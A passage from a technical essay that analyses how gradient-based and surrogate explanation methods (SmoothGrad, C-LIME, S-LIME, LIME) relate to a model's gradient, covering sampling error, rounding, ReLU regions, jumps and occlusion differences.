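The Hessian is usually unknown, but the standard error of the slopes can be estimated from the fit's residuals. Regression software usually assumes that the residuals have the same spread everywhere, so it reports a variance of σ²‖H‖²/(2n), which omits the second term of the formula. The assumption fails because the residuals are largest for distant perturbations, which also have the most influence on the slopes. With one feature and H = 1, at the σ and n used above, the reported standard error would be 0.0022 when the true one is 0.0050. Heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which the same software commonly offers, include both terms. Another way to estimate the standard error is to repeat the run with different random seeds and measure how much the slopes vary.

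To compare SmoothGrad with C-LIME, one needs the standard error of the difference between them. If the two runs draw separate perturbations, their variances add. If they share the same perturbations, their errors are positively correlated, with a covariance equal to SmoothGrad's variance, so that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{C-LIME}_j - \mathrm{SG}_j) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \left( \frac{\|H\|^2}{2} + (H^2)_{jj} \right)$$

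In the ten-feature example, sharing lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.0089 to 0.0077. In either case, sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 0.01 in a single slope.

### Paired perturbations

Pairing each sampled perturbation ε with −ε removes most of this error. In SmoothGrad, the terms Hε and −Hε cancel in the average. In C-LIME, the quadratic term is the same at both points, so it does not affect the slope. For a quadratic model, SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient from a single pair, and C-LIME does so from d pairs in independent directions. For other smooth models, the standard error falls from order σ/√n to order σ²/√n.

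Pairing doesn't change the expected explanation, so the smoothing gap stays the same. It can also increase the variance. The running example is antisymmetric around the origin, so the output at −ε is the negative of the output at ε, and the second query adds no information. Half the queries are wasted, which doubles the variance. This is the worst case, and it requires the Hessian at x to be close to zero.

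Pairing helps most when the goal is to measure the smoothing gap itself. The gap shrinks like σ², but without pairing the standard error shrinks only like σ, so a smaller σ makes the gap harder to distinguish from noise even though each explanation becomes more accurate. In the running example at x = (0.2, 0), the gap for feature 1 is −0.107 at σ = 0.1 and −0.0011 at σ = 0.01. Without pairing, C-LIME needs about 7,000 queries at σ = 0.1 and 660,000 at σ = 0.01 to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the gap. With pairing, the standard error shrinks at the same rate as the gap, so about 900 queries are enough at either scale.

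### Averages of function values

Optimization researchers also estimate gradients from queried outputs, and their sample-size bounds look as if they should apply to C-LIME. Most of their estimators, however, average products of outputs and perturbations instead of fitting a regression. The simplest is

$$\frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\varepsilon_i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

By Stein's lemma, the estimator's expected value is the averaged gradient, as for SmoothGrad and C-LIME. But the constant f(x) adds an error of about f(x)/(σ√n) to each slope, as in a centered fit without an intercept, unless the user first subtracts f(x) from every output. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calls the version without subtraction a one-point estimator and the version with subtraction a two-point estimator, and also reports that the two-point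 estimator has a much lower variance.

Even with the baseline subtracted, an average is less accurate than a fit. For a linear model with gradient g, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{(d+1)\,\|g\|^2}{n}$$

which doesn't depend on σ. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, by Berahas and colleagues, derives this formula and explains the cause. The average is correct only if the sampled perturbations have exactly the covariance σ²I, and a finite sample never does. Least squares divides by the covariance that the sample actually has, so C-LIME recovers a linear model exactly.

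A logistic model with one feature, f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has a gradient of 0.24 at the input where the probability is 0.6. With σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average without a baseline has a standard error of 0.19, almost as large as the gradient. With the same perturbations, subtracting the baseline reduces the standard error to 0.011, and fitting a line reduces it to 0.0002.

In 2021 simulations by Berahas and colleagues on a linear function with 32 inputs, averages over 128 perturbations came within 50% of the gradient only about half the time. C-LIME would need 33 queries to recover that gradient exactly. On a curved test function without output noise, reducing σ improved the estimates from finite differences and linear interpolation but had no visible effect on those from averaging. Linear interpolation is a linear fit with just enough points to determine it, so it is a better guide than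 averaging to how C-LIME behaves.

The general bounds include the same irreducible error. Nesterov bounds the average squared length of an estimate from a single perturbation by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 L^2 (d+6)^3}{2} + 2(d+4)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, pairing replaces the first term with σ⁴M²(d+8)⁴/18 but leaves the second unchanged. This preprint became the paper by Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), which later work commonly cites for Gaussian smoothing.

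Berahas and colleagues derive sample sizes from such variances. For 20 features, their simplified upper bound is about 1.4 million perturbations to keep the error within 10% of the gradient's length with 95% probability. Their lower bound for a linear model is 1,160, and the exact formula above gives a typical error of 10% at 2,100. The upper bound is loose because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes little about the distribution of the errors.

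Newer work has improved the constants more than the dependence on dimension. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) looks for the perturbations that minimize the variance of a two-point estimate. If the estimate is unbiased as the step shrinks, the paper's formula gives a minimum variance of (d − 1)‖∇f(x)‖² per perturbation, barely below the (d + 1)‖∇f(x)‖² for Gaussian perturbations. The variance bound in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) also combines a term in σ⁴ with a gradient term that doesn't shrink with σ. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, still describes the factor d as the penalty for working without gradients.

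Perturbing fewer directions can reduce the number of samples needed. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) perturbs a model's parameters along only q directions, and its bias bound depends on q instead of d. The estimate then recovers only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. An explanation built this way would have the same limit, however many samples it used.

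### Noisy and rounded outputs

Small scales do hurt when the outputs contain errors that don't shrink with σ. Suppose each query returns f(a) plus independent noise with standard deviation η, perhaps because the model uses random dropout when it makes predictions. C-LIME's slopes then acquire an additional error of

$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma \sqrt{n}}$$

Pairing doesn't reduce this error, because the noise at x + ε and x − ε doesn't cancel. SmoothGrad avoids the problem if it has access to the gradients, since it never divides by σ.

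C-LIME's total random error is therefore smallest at an intermediate scale. Without pairing, the errors from curvature and noise are equal when σ² = η/√K, where K is the bracket in C-LIME's variance formula. In the ten-feature example, K is 7, so for η = 0.003 the two errors are equal at σ ≈ 0.034. Well below that scale, each halving of σ requires about four times as many samples for the same accuracy.

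Rounding behaves like random noise only if the outputs spread over enough rounding steps. An interface that returns probabilities to two decimals introduces errors of up to 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.0029. In the logistic example at σ = 0.1, the outputs vary by about 0.024, which is more than two steps of 0.01, so the formula applies. With 1,000 samples, rounding adds an error of only 0.0009.

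At smaller scales, the result depends on where the prediction lies between two rounding boundaries. The table gives the slopes expected with unlimited samples at two nearly identical inputs, both with a true gradient of 0.24.

| σ | Slope at probability 0.600 | Slope at probability 0.605 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 3.99 |

At σ = 0.001 and a probability of 0.600, every perturbed output rounds to 0.60, so the surrogate fits a constant. At a probability of 0.605, half of the outputs round to 0.60 and half to 0.61, so the surrogate fits a jump of 0.01 over a tiny distance. In either case, two runs with different seeds would give similar results, and more samples would reduce the variation between runs without correcting the error.

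For a nearly linear model, this bias stays below about 1.5% if the outputs' standard deviation, approximately σ‖∇f(x)‖, is at least half a rounding step. In the logistic example, that requires σ of at least 0.021. A user without the gradient can instead count the distinct values among the returned outputs, because a surrogate fitted to only two or three values mostly reflects the rounding.

Low-precision arithmetic causes the same problem less visibly. Between 0.5 and 1, adjacent numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are 0.0039 apart. A probability in this range is therefore only slightly more precise than one rounded to two decimals, even if the software prints eight digits. Requesting the output in 32-bit precision helps only if the model computes it in that precision.

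## Checking whether the model has a usable gradient

The σ² rule for the smoothing gap assumes a smooth model. A ReLU network has kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the output doesn't, and these change how fast explanations converge to the gradient. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the jumps also break the equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME.

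The table compares two one-dimensional models at x = 0.1. The ReLU, max(0, t), has a gradient of 1 at x. The step function, which is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t, has a gradient of 0 at x.

| σ | ReLU, both methods | Step, SmoothGrad | Step, C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

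### The effect of a kink

The ReLU's gradient is 1 to the right of the kink and 0 to the left, so its average is the probability that a perturbed input is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = P(x + \varepsilon > 0) = \Phi(x/\sigma)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The output has no jump, so Stein's lemma applies and C-LIME has the same expected slope. The gap is 16% of the gradient when σ equals the distance to the kink, 2.3% when σ is half that distance, and 0.13% when it is a third. As σ shrinks further, the gap falls faster than any power of σ, because almost no samples reach the kink.

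The Taylor estimate misses this gap entirely because every higher derivative at x is zero. Comparing two scales can also mislead, because a slope that barely changes when σ is halved may still be far from the gradient. Between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the slope moves only from 0.54 to 0.58, and the formula based on the σ² rate would give a gap of −0.05 when the actual gap is −0.46.

If x lies exactly on the kink, both methods have an expected slope of 0.5 at every scale. The gradient doesn't exist there, and software reports a value set by convention, usually 0.

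### How far a ReLU network stays linear

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. This applies to the scores, not to softmax probabilities, which are curved inside a region. Let z_k(x) be the value that enters ReLU unit k. The distance from x to the nearest region boundary is then

$$r = \min_k \frac{|z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)\|}$$

The numerator measures how far unit k is from switching on or off, and the denominator measures how fast it approaches that point. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proved in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) that the formula gives the exact distance from x to the nearest switch. The gradient is constant within that distance of x, and sometimes farther out, because neighboring regions can share the same linear function.

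We can turn r into a bound on the smoothing gap. Perpendicular to any one boundary, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so it crosses that boundary with probability at most Φ(−r/σ). Adding this up over N units bounds the chance of leaving the region. If no gradient is longer than G, then

$$\| \mathrm{gap}_\sigma(x) \| \le 2 G N\, \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For a network with 192 units, σ = r/4 keeps the chance of leaving the region to about 0.6%.

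In practice, r is tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured it on fully connected networks trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Averaged over 10,000 random inputs, r stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so no single σ is small enough for every input. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes the result as both a lower and an upper bound, but Hanin and Rolnick proved only the lower bound, for networks with random initial weights, and observed the upper one in their experiments.

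For a four-layer network on MNIST, Lee and colleagues found a median r of 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a sixth of one gray level in an 8-bit image. Training that rewarded larger regions raised the median to 0.009 at the same accuracy. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) had also reported small regions in normally trained networks and proposed a similar remedy.

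SmoothGrad's usual noise, at least 10% of the pixel range, is many times larger than r, so the bound above is useless at that scale.

### What changes at a region boundary

Crossing a boundary matters only if the gradient changes there. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) counted the linear regions along paths between training images and slightly shifted copies of them, and measured how far the network's output deviated from a straight line on each path. Across two image networks and several training settings, the rank correlation between the two measurements ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. As they widened one network past the point where it could fit all its training labels, the number of regions kept growing while the output became closer to linear.

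This is better evidence about surrogates than about gradients. An output can stay within 0.001 of a straight line while zigzagging around it with slopes of 1 and −1. A surrogate fitted over many zigzags would return the trend, but the gradient at x would depend on which side of a zigzag x fell on. Measuring the gradient's instability requires comparing gradients at nearby inputs. Lee and colleagues sampled inputs near x and recorded how much the gradient changed on a larger image network, where finding r took too much computation.

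Newer work suggests the position of x also matters. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how often units switched along straight lines between cases in a breast cancer dataset. Training reduced the count between cases of the same class and raised it between cases of different classes. They also cite earlier work in which regions moved away from the data and toward the decision boundary late in training. Such a shift could leave the averages that Hanin and Rolnick measured roughly constant. We therefore expect gradients to be less stable for borderline predictions than for clear ones.

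Someone who can only query the model can't compute r, but can check whether a set of perturbations stayed in one region by fitting C-LIME to the scores with several times more samples than coefficients. If the residuals are zero to numerical precision, one linear function fits all the samples, and its slopes are the gradient, without smoothing or sampling error. If the slopes are also zero, the samples lie on a flat piece. For a two-class model that returns only a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the difference between the scores, which is also linear within a region.

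### The effect of a jump

For the step function, every gradient that SmoothGrad samples is zero, so it returns zero at any scale. C-LIME does detect the step. Its expected slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int_{-x}^{\infty} t\, \varphi_\sigma(t)\, dt = \varphi_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

This slope peaks at 2.42, when σ equals the distance to the step, then falls rapidly as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.02, only about one sample in 3.5 million crosses the step, so almost every run returns exactly zero. Away from the step, C-LIME therefore still converges to the gradient, although it disagrees with SmoothGrad before it converges. At the step itself, the slope is 0.40/σ, which grows without bound as σ shrinks.

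At σ = 0.1, neither the slope of 2.42 nor the gradient of zero is a good guide to how the output responds to changes in x. The output is already at its maximum, so raising x can't increase it as the slope suggests. Lowering x by a little more than 0.1 would take the output from 1 to 0, even though the zero gradient suggests that x doesn't matter.

### The condition that Theorem 1 needs

These results contradict Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues, which they state for any function. The C-LIME half of the theorem holds even for models with jumps. The error is in the SmoothGrad half, where their stated condition for Stein's lemma wrongly allows step functions.

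To see what goes wrong, suppose f jumps by J at a point s and is smooth elsewhere. Integrating by parts separately on each side of s leaves an extra term:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] + J\, \varphi_\sigma(s - x)$$

The left-hand side is C-LIME's slope, which includes the jump. The averaged gradient leaves it out.

The two agree if the derivative accounts for every change in the output, meaning that for all a < b

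$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_a^b f'(t)\, dt$$

A function with this property is absolutely continuous on every bounded interval, which is enough for the two explanations to match, provided f′ has a finite expected size. To show this, we can write f(x + t) − f(x) as the integral of f′(x + s) for s from 0 to t, multiply by t φ_σ(t)/σ², and integrate over t. The result weights the derivative at x + s by q(s) from the comparison of noise distributions. For Gaussian noise, q(s) is the density φ_σ(s), which is also the weight SmoothGrad uses.

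The step function fails the condition because it rises by 1 while its derivative integrates to 0. A continuous function can also fail it. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return zero for it and C-LIME would return a positive slope.

With several features and independent noise, the proof treats one feature at a time. The model must therefore be absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to a feature axis, and each partial derivative must have a finite expected absolute value. Ordinary networks built from linear layers, ReLU, tanh, max pooling and softmax meet both conditions. The theorem holds even where the model has kinks, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected explanation for a ReLU network at every σ.

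For models with jumps, a corrected theorem can use the average output over the neighborhood, E[f(x + ε)]. Differentiating this average with respect to x moves the derivative onto the Gaussian density:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}$$

C-LIME thus returns the gradient of the average output, even for a model with jumps, as long as the model's outputs don't grow too fast. SmoothGrad returns the average of the gradients. For absolutely continuous models, the two are equal because the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter.

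The robustness result of Agarwal and colleagues needs the same correction. Their Theorem 2 bounds how fast C-LIME's explanation can change between inputs, and the bound is proportional to the gradient's maximum norm. For a step function that norm is zero, so the explanation should be the same everywhere. But at σ = 0.1, it is 3.99 at the step and 2.42 at a distance of 0.1 from it.

The theorem holds for a smooth but very steep model, but sampling error can make it appear to fail. Take f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000t)) at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.1. SmoothGrad and C-LIME both have an expected slope of 2.42, but SmoothGrad depends on the few samples that land on the steep part, where the gradient reaches 250. With 50 samples, its standard error is about 2.8, compared with 0.5 for C-LIME. For models that are nearly quadratic over the neighborhood, SmoothGrad has the smaller standard error.

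### Trees, forests and quantized models

Decision trees, random forests and standard boosted trees have constant outputs between their split points. The gradient there is zero, so gradient methods can't detect a trend at any scale. A surrogate still can if the steps in the output are small and close together relative to σ, as it can with rounded outputs.

Quantized models use fewer bits for their numbers, and the effect on the gradient depends on which numbers are rounded. Rounding only the weights of a ReLU network leaves it continuous, with a slightly different gradient. Rounding the values passed between layers turns it into a step function, whose true gradient is zero. Training software often treats this rounding as if its derivative were 1 (the straight-through estimator), so it can return a nonzero gradient for such a model. A surrogate at a very small scale would disagree with that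 gradient.

In 2022, Gaudel and colleagues tested S-LIME, which samples at the intended scale, on piecewise-constant models. At small scales, S-LIME returned coefficients of zero, a result the researchers call mathematically consistent but useless. They also compared S-LIME with LIME, using the scale that gave each method its highest average R², the share of the output's variance that the linear fit explains. The table gives the results for two tabular datasets.

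| Model | Diabetes, S-LIME | Diabetes, LIME | Compas, S-LIME | Compas, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

S-LIME had a clear advantage on most of the smooth models and none on the trees and forests. For Fast Shapelets, a decision tree for time series, S-LIME's R² was lower than LIME's on one dataset (0.15 against 0.19) and higher on the other (0.25 against 0.19). On the second dataset, S-LIME also found more of the segments that the model used (coverage of 0.68 against 0.45).

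The low R² values are unsurprising because, for a single step under Gaussian noise, the best linear fit explains at most 2/π (about 64%) of the variance, regardless of the noise scale or number of samples.

For piecewise-constant models, Gaudel and colleagues advise users to widen the neighborhood or use a rule-based surrogate. Widening produces nonzero slopes, but their ranking can depend on the width. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output when feature 1 is positive and 2 when feature 2 is positive, and the input is (0.1, 0.3). C-LIME's slopes are (2.42, 0.09) at σ = 0.1 and (0.40, 0.76) at σ = 1, and the ranking reverses at σ ≈ 0.24. The gradient is zero for both features, so users can't rely on it to choose between the rankings. The rule "if both features are positive, the output is 3" describes this prediction without requiring users to choose a scale.

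## Checking what the surrogate's features stand for

Default LIME does not recover the gradient, even when the model is smooth, the kernel is narrow and the number of samples is unlimited, because it switches features off instead of shifting them slightly. It replaces whole segments of an image, called superpixels, with a reference color, and it deletes words from a text. A narrower kernel only changes the weights of these distant samples.

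On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.7‖x‖ between LIME's samples and the image x. Blacking out half of an image gives roughly this distance, because √0.5 is about 0.71. By default, LIME instead fills a segment with its mean color, which keeps the samples closer to x.

### The slope of an on/off feature

Let zⱼ be 1 if feature j keeps its value xⱼ and 0 if it takes the reference value rⱼ, and let g(z) be the model's output at the resulting input. LIME draws every pattern of ones and zeros with equal probability. With Euclidean distance, a pattern with k features off has the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), which is a product of one factor per feature. The features therefore stay independent after weighting, and each is on with probability

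$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

Suppose that the surrogate has an intercept and no penalty. Because the features are independent, the slope for feature j is its covariance with the output divided by its variance, p(1 − p). Write A for the mean output when feature j is on and B for the mean output when it is off. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(z_j, g) = pA - p\left[ pA + (1-p)B \right] = p(1-p)(A - B)$$

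and the slope is

$$w_j = A - B = \mathbb{E}[g(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[g(z) \mid z_j = 0]$$

As ν goes to zero, p goes to 1, so all the other features are almost always on. The slope then tends to

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } r_j)$$

As the sampling neighborhood shrinks, each of the surrogate's slopes approaches the occlusion difference for its feature, which is the change in output when a reference value replaces that feature. With a fixed ridge penalty, the slopes would go to zero instead.

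We can apply this to the running example at x = (0.5, 1) with a reference of 0 for both features. LIME can query the model at only four points:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | on | on | 1.717 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 1.262 |
| (0.5, 0) | on | off | 0.455 |
| (0, 0) | off | off | 0 |

Switching feature 1 on adds 0.455 and switching feature 2 on adds 1.262, whether the other feature is on or off. A linear surrogate with slopes (0.455, 1.262) therefore fits all four points exactly, whatever the points' weights.

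A slope of this kind is a change in output, while the gradient is a rate per unit of input, so comparing them requires multiplying the gradient by the input minus the reference. The gradient at (0.5, 1) is (−0.832, 0.810), and multiplying it by the input gives (−0.416, 0.810). The two explanations disagree about the sign of feature 1's effect, and changing the kernel width cannot fix this because the surrogate returns the same slopes at every width.

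The kernel width does matter when features interact. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a reference of 0, each feature has an effect only when the other is on, so each slope equals p. The slope is 0.5 for a very wide kernel, 0.62 at ν = 1 and 0.88 at ν = 0.5, and it tends to 1 as the kernel narrows. Here the limit does equal the gradient times the input, because the product is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

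Without an intercept, as in the formula that Tan and colleagues give for LIME, the limit for feature j becomes

$$D_j + \frac{f(x) - \sum_k D_k}{d}$$

where Dⱼ is its occlusion difference and d is the number of features. The fit has to reproduce f(x) from the slopes alone, so it spreads whatever the occlusion differences leave unexplained evenly over all features. In the running example nothing is left over, but adding 1 to the model's output would raise both slopes by 0.5.

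### The removal path

The occlusion difference does contain gradients, but not only the one at x. Suppose we fade feature j gradually from its reference value to its actual value while the other features stay at x. Adding up the changes along the way gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j = r_j) = (x_j - r_j) \int_0^1 \partial_j f\big(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ set to } r_j + t(x_j - r_j)\big)\, dt$$

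The integral is the average partial derivative along the removal path. For feature 1 of the running example, the partial derivative is 2 at the reference, zero at x₁ = 0.39 and −0.832 at the input. Its average over the path is 0.909, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the slope of 0.455. The output is falling at x₁ = 0.5 but is still higher than at 0, so the negative derivative and the positive slope both have the correct sign.

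For a short path, a Taylor expansion gives

$$(x_j - r_j)\, \partial_j f(x) - \frac{(x_j - r_j)^2}{2}\, \partial_j^2 f(x) + \dots$$

Constant curvature doesn't cancel here because the samples all lie on the reference's side of x, rather than symmetrically around it. For f(t) = t² at t = 1 with a reference of 0, the occlusion difference is 1, but the gradient times the input is 2.

If the second derivative along the path never exceeds L in absolute value, the surrogate's slope differs from the gradient times the distance to the reference by at most L(xⱼ − rⱼ)²/2. For feature 1, L is 8 and the bound is 1, while the actual difference is 0.871. The bound depends on the distance to the reference but not on the kernel width. Moving the reference for feature 1 from 0 to 0.4 changes its slope from 0.455 to −0.045, which at least has the same sign as the gradient times the remaining distance, −0.083.

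### Partial removal in S-LIME

For images and time series, S-LIME removes each segment only partly. Gaudel and colleagues draw every zⱼ independently and uniformly from [1 − σ, 1] and mix the input with the reference:

$$z_j\, x_u + (1 - z_j)\, r_u \quad \text{for every pixel } u \text{ in segment } j$$

At σ = 0.1, each segment keeps between 90% and 100% of its difference from the reference. As σ goes to zero, the surrogate's slope tends to the derivative of the output with respect to zⱼ. By the chain rule, this is

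$$\sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} (x_u - r_u)\, \partial_u f(x)$$

The limit is the gradient times the difference between the input and the reference, summed over the segment. The researchers write it as a gradient, which is correct in terms of z, but it depends on the reference. Their reference is a black image, so a black pixel contributes nothing to its segment's sum, however large its partial derivative.

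The formula for uniform noise gives S-LIME's expected slopes in the running example. Each feature is its own segment here.

| σ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.488 | 1.284 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 1.091 |
| 0.1 | −0.323 | 0.872 |
| 0.01 | −0.407 | 0.817 |
| Limit | −0.416 | 0.810 |

At σ = 1, the samples cover the whole removal path and the slopes are close to the occlusion differences. The slopes and differences aren't equal because least squares gives more weight to gradients in the middle of the path. The slope for feature 1 changes sign at σ ≈ 0.43.

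The gap in the table shrinks in proportion to σ, not σ², because the samples lie on one side of x. Their center is at zⱼ = 1 − σ/2 for every segment, so with a black reference and σ = 0.1, the average sample is the original image at 95% brightness. To first order, the gap for segment j is

$$-\frac{\sigma}{2} \sum_k \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial z_j\, \partial z_k}$$

evaluated with all features on. Sampling from [1 − σ/2, 1 + σ/2] would restore the σ² rate, although some pixels might leave their permitted range. Alternatively, one can keep the one-sided samples and compute the gradient at their center, still multiplying it by the full difference between input and reference.

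In the 2022 experiments, S-LIME had a higher best average R² than LIME on the CIFAR-10 images for both networks tested, AlexNet (0.84 against 0.55) and VGG16 (0.69 against 0.50). On the MNIST digits, it scored higher for AlexNet (0.80 against 0.58) and about the same for VGG16 (0.56 against 0.57). The largest difference was for a ResNet on one of the time-series datasets (0.73 against 0.10). Each score measures how well a linear model fits in that method's own neighborhood. The results suggest that these networks are closer to linear under partial removal, but they don't measure how close the slopes are to the gradient.

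### Quantile bins in tabular LIME

For tabular data, a feature is "on" when the sample's value falls in the same bin as x's. The default sampler picks one of the feature's four quartile bins with equal probability, then draws a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian. The kernel weights each sample by how many features fall in a different bin from x's. The features are again independent after weighting, so the slope for feature j is the mean output when feature j falls in x's bin minus the mean output when it falls in another.

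In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive an explicit formula for the expected coefficients without a penalty, which reduces to this difference of means. For a linear model with slope aⱼ for feature j, the coefficient is

$$a_j \left( m_{\text{own}} - \text{average of } m_{\text{other}} \right)$$

where m is the mean of the sampled values in a bin. The kernel width cancels out, as it did in the running example.

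The number of bins doesn't cancel. Suppose a feature's training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the model's slope for that feature is 1. The table gives LIME's expected coefficient for five values of the feature.

| Value at x | Gradient | LIME, 4 bins | LIME, 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

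With four bins, the coefficient changes sign when the feature crosses zero, and all inputs in the same bin have the same coefficient. With five bins, values near the center have a coefficient of zero, because the mean of the middle bin equals the average of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this in a simulation with ten such features, where every coefficient went from clearly nonzero with four bins to nearly zero with five.

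They describe the coefficients for linear models as proportional to the model's slopes. This holds for each feature separately, but each feature has its own multiplier, which can be zero or negative, so the explanation may not preserve the slopes' signs or ranking. Suppose a linear model has slopes 1 and 2, and x has the values 9 and 1 on two features like the one in the table. With four bins, LIME's coefficients are 10 and 6.67, so the feature with the smaller slope ranks first.

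Using finer bins doesn't make the coefficient converge to the gradient either. As the number of bins grows, the mean of x's own bin approaches xⱼ, and the average of the others approaches the overall mean. For a linear model, the coefficient therefore approaches aⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and the overall mean, which is again the gradient times the difference between the input and a reference. Comparing slopes with a raw gradient requires turning discretization off.

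The same paper states that all the coefficients go to zero as the width does, which conflicts with its formula for linear models. In the general formula, the numerator and denominator both go to zero, and their ratio tends to the difference between the mean output over the box of bins containing x and the mean output when feature j moves to another bin. The experiments do show coefficients of zero at very small widths, but they used LIME's default ridge penalty, which would produce those zeros.

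For some nonlinear models, the coefficients changed sign as the width varied. The difference of means implies that this can happen only if features interact, because in an additive model each coefficient depends only on its own feature at any width.

#### Weights based on the actual distance

In their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg keep the bins but base each sample's weight on its actual distance from x. A narrow kernel then concentrates on samples near x, but this does not necessarily recover the gradient. For the linear model 10x₁ − 10x₂, they found coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

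Their formula for this case is also aⱼ times a difference of means, if we read its scale parameter as a standard deviation. As the width changes, the center of the weighted samples moves between x and the training mean. When it falls exactly on the midpoint of the bin, the samples inside and outside the bin have the same mean, so the second feature disappears.

We can also work out what happens as the width goes to zero. The samples inside the bin concentrate at xⱼ. Those outside can't get any closer than the nearest bin edge, so they concentrate there. For a continuous model, the slope tends to

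$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ moved to the nearest bin edge})$$

The surrogate's slope is another occlusion difference, with the bin edge as the reference. If the nearest edge lies above xⱼ, a feature with a positive gradient gets a negative slope. Measuring the true distance isn't enough, because the surrogate's input still records only whether a sample is inside the bin.

### Superpixels in image LIME

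The default image version weights samples by cosine distance, which depends on the total number of segments removed. This weighting makes the segments dependent on each other, so the difference of means is exact only for a very wide kernel. As the kernel narrows, the result still approaches the occlusion difference, because the original image and the images with one segment removed dominate the fit.

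For the wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive the same difference of means as above. They also obtain the coefficients for a linear model with a slope a_u for each pixel u:

$$\sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} a_u\, (x_u - r_u)$$

This holds at every width, and it equals S-LIME's limit because a linear model's gradient is constant along the whole removal path.

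The formula also implies that filling segments with their mean color can hide a segment that matters. Suppose a model measures the total brightness of one segment of a grayscale image, so that a_u is 1 for every pixel in that segment. Replacing the segment with its mean doesn't change the total, so its coefficient is zero even though no other segment affects the output. With a black reference, the coefficient would equal the total brightness. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that a segment can matter and still get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks almost the same.

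They also compare LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference image r to x and multiplies the average by x − r. In their experiments on sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficients were similar to the integrated gradients summed over each segment. Both methods average partial derivatives over a path. However, integrated gradients fades in all the pixels together, while LIME compares the model's outputs with a segment present and absent as the other segments are randomly turned on or off.

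For any quadratic model, we can show that the two are equal when the kernel is very wide. The gradient of a quadratic model is linear in the input, so the average gradient over any set of points is the gradient at their average. Along the straight line, the average point is halfway between r and x. In LIME's samples, each of the other segments is on half the time, so the average is also halfway, and the segment's own removal path has the same midpoint. Both methods therefore return

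$$\sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} (x_u - r_u)\, \partial_u f\left( \frac{x + r}{2} \right)$$

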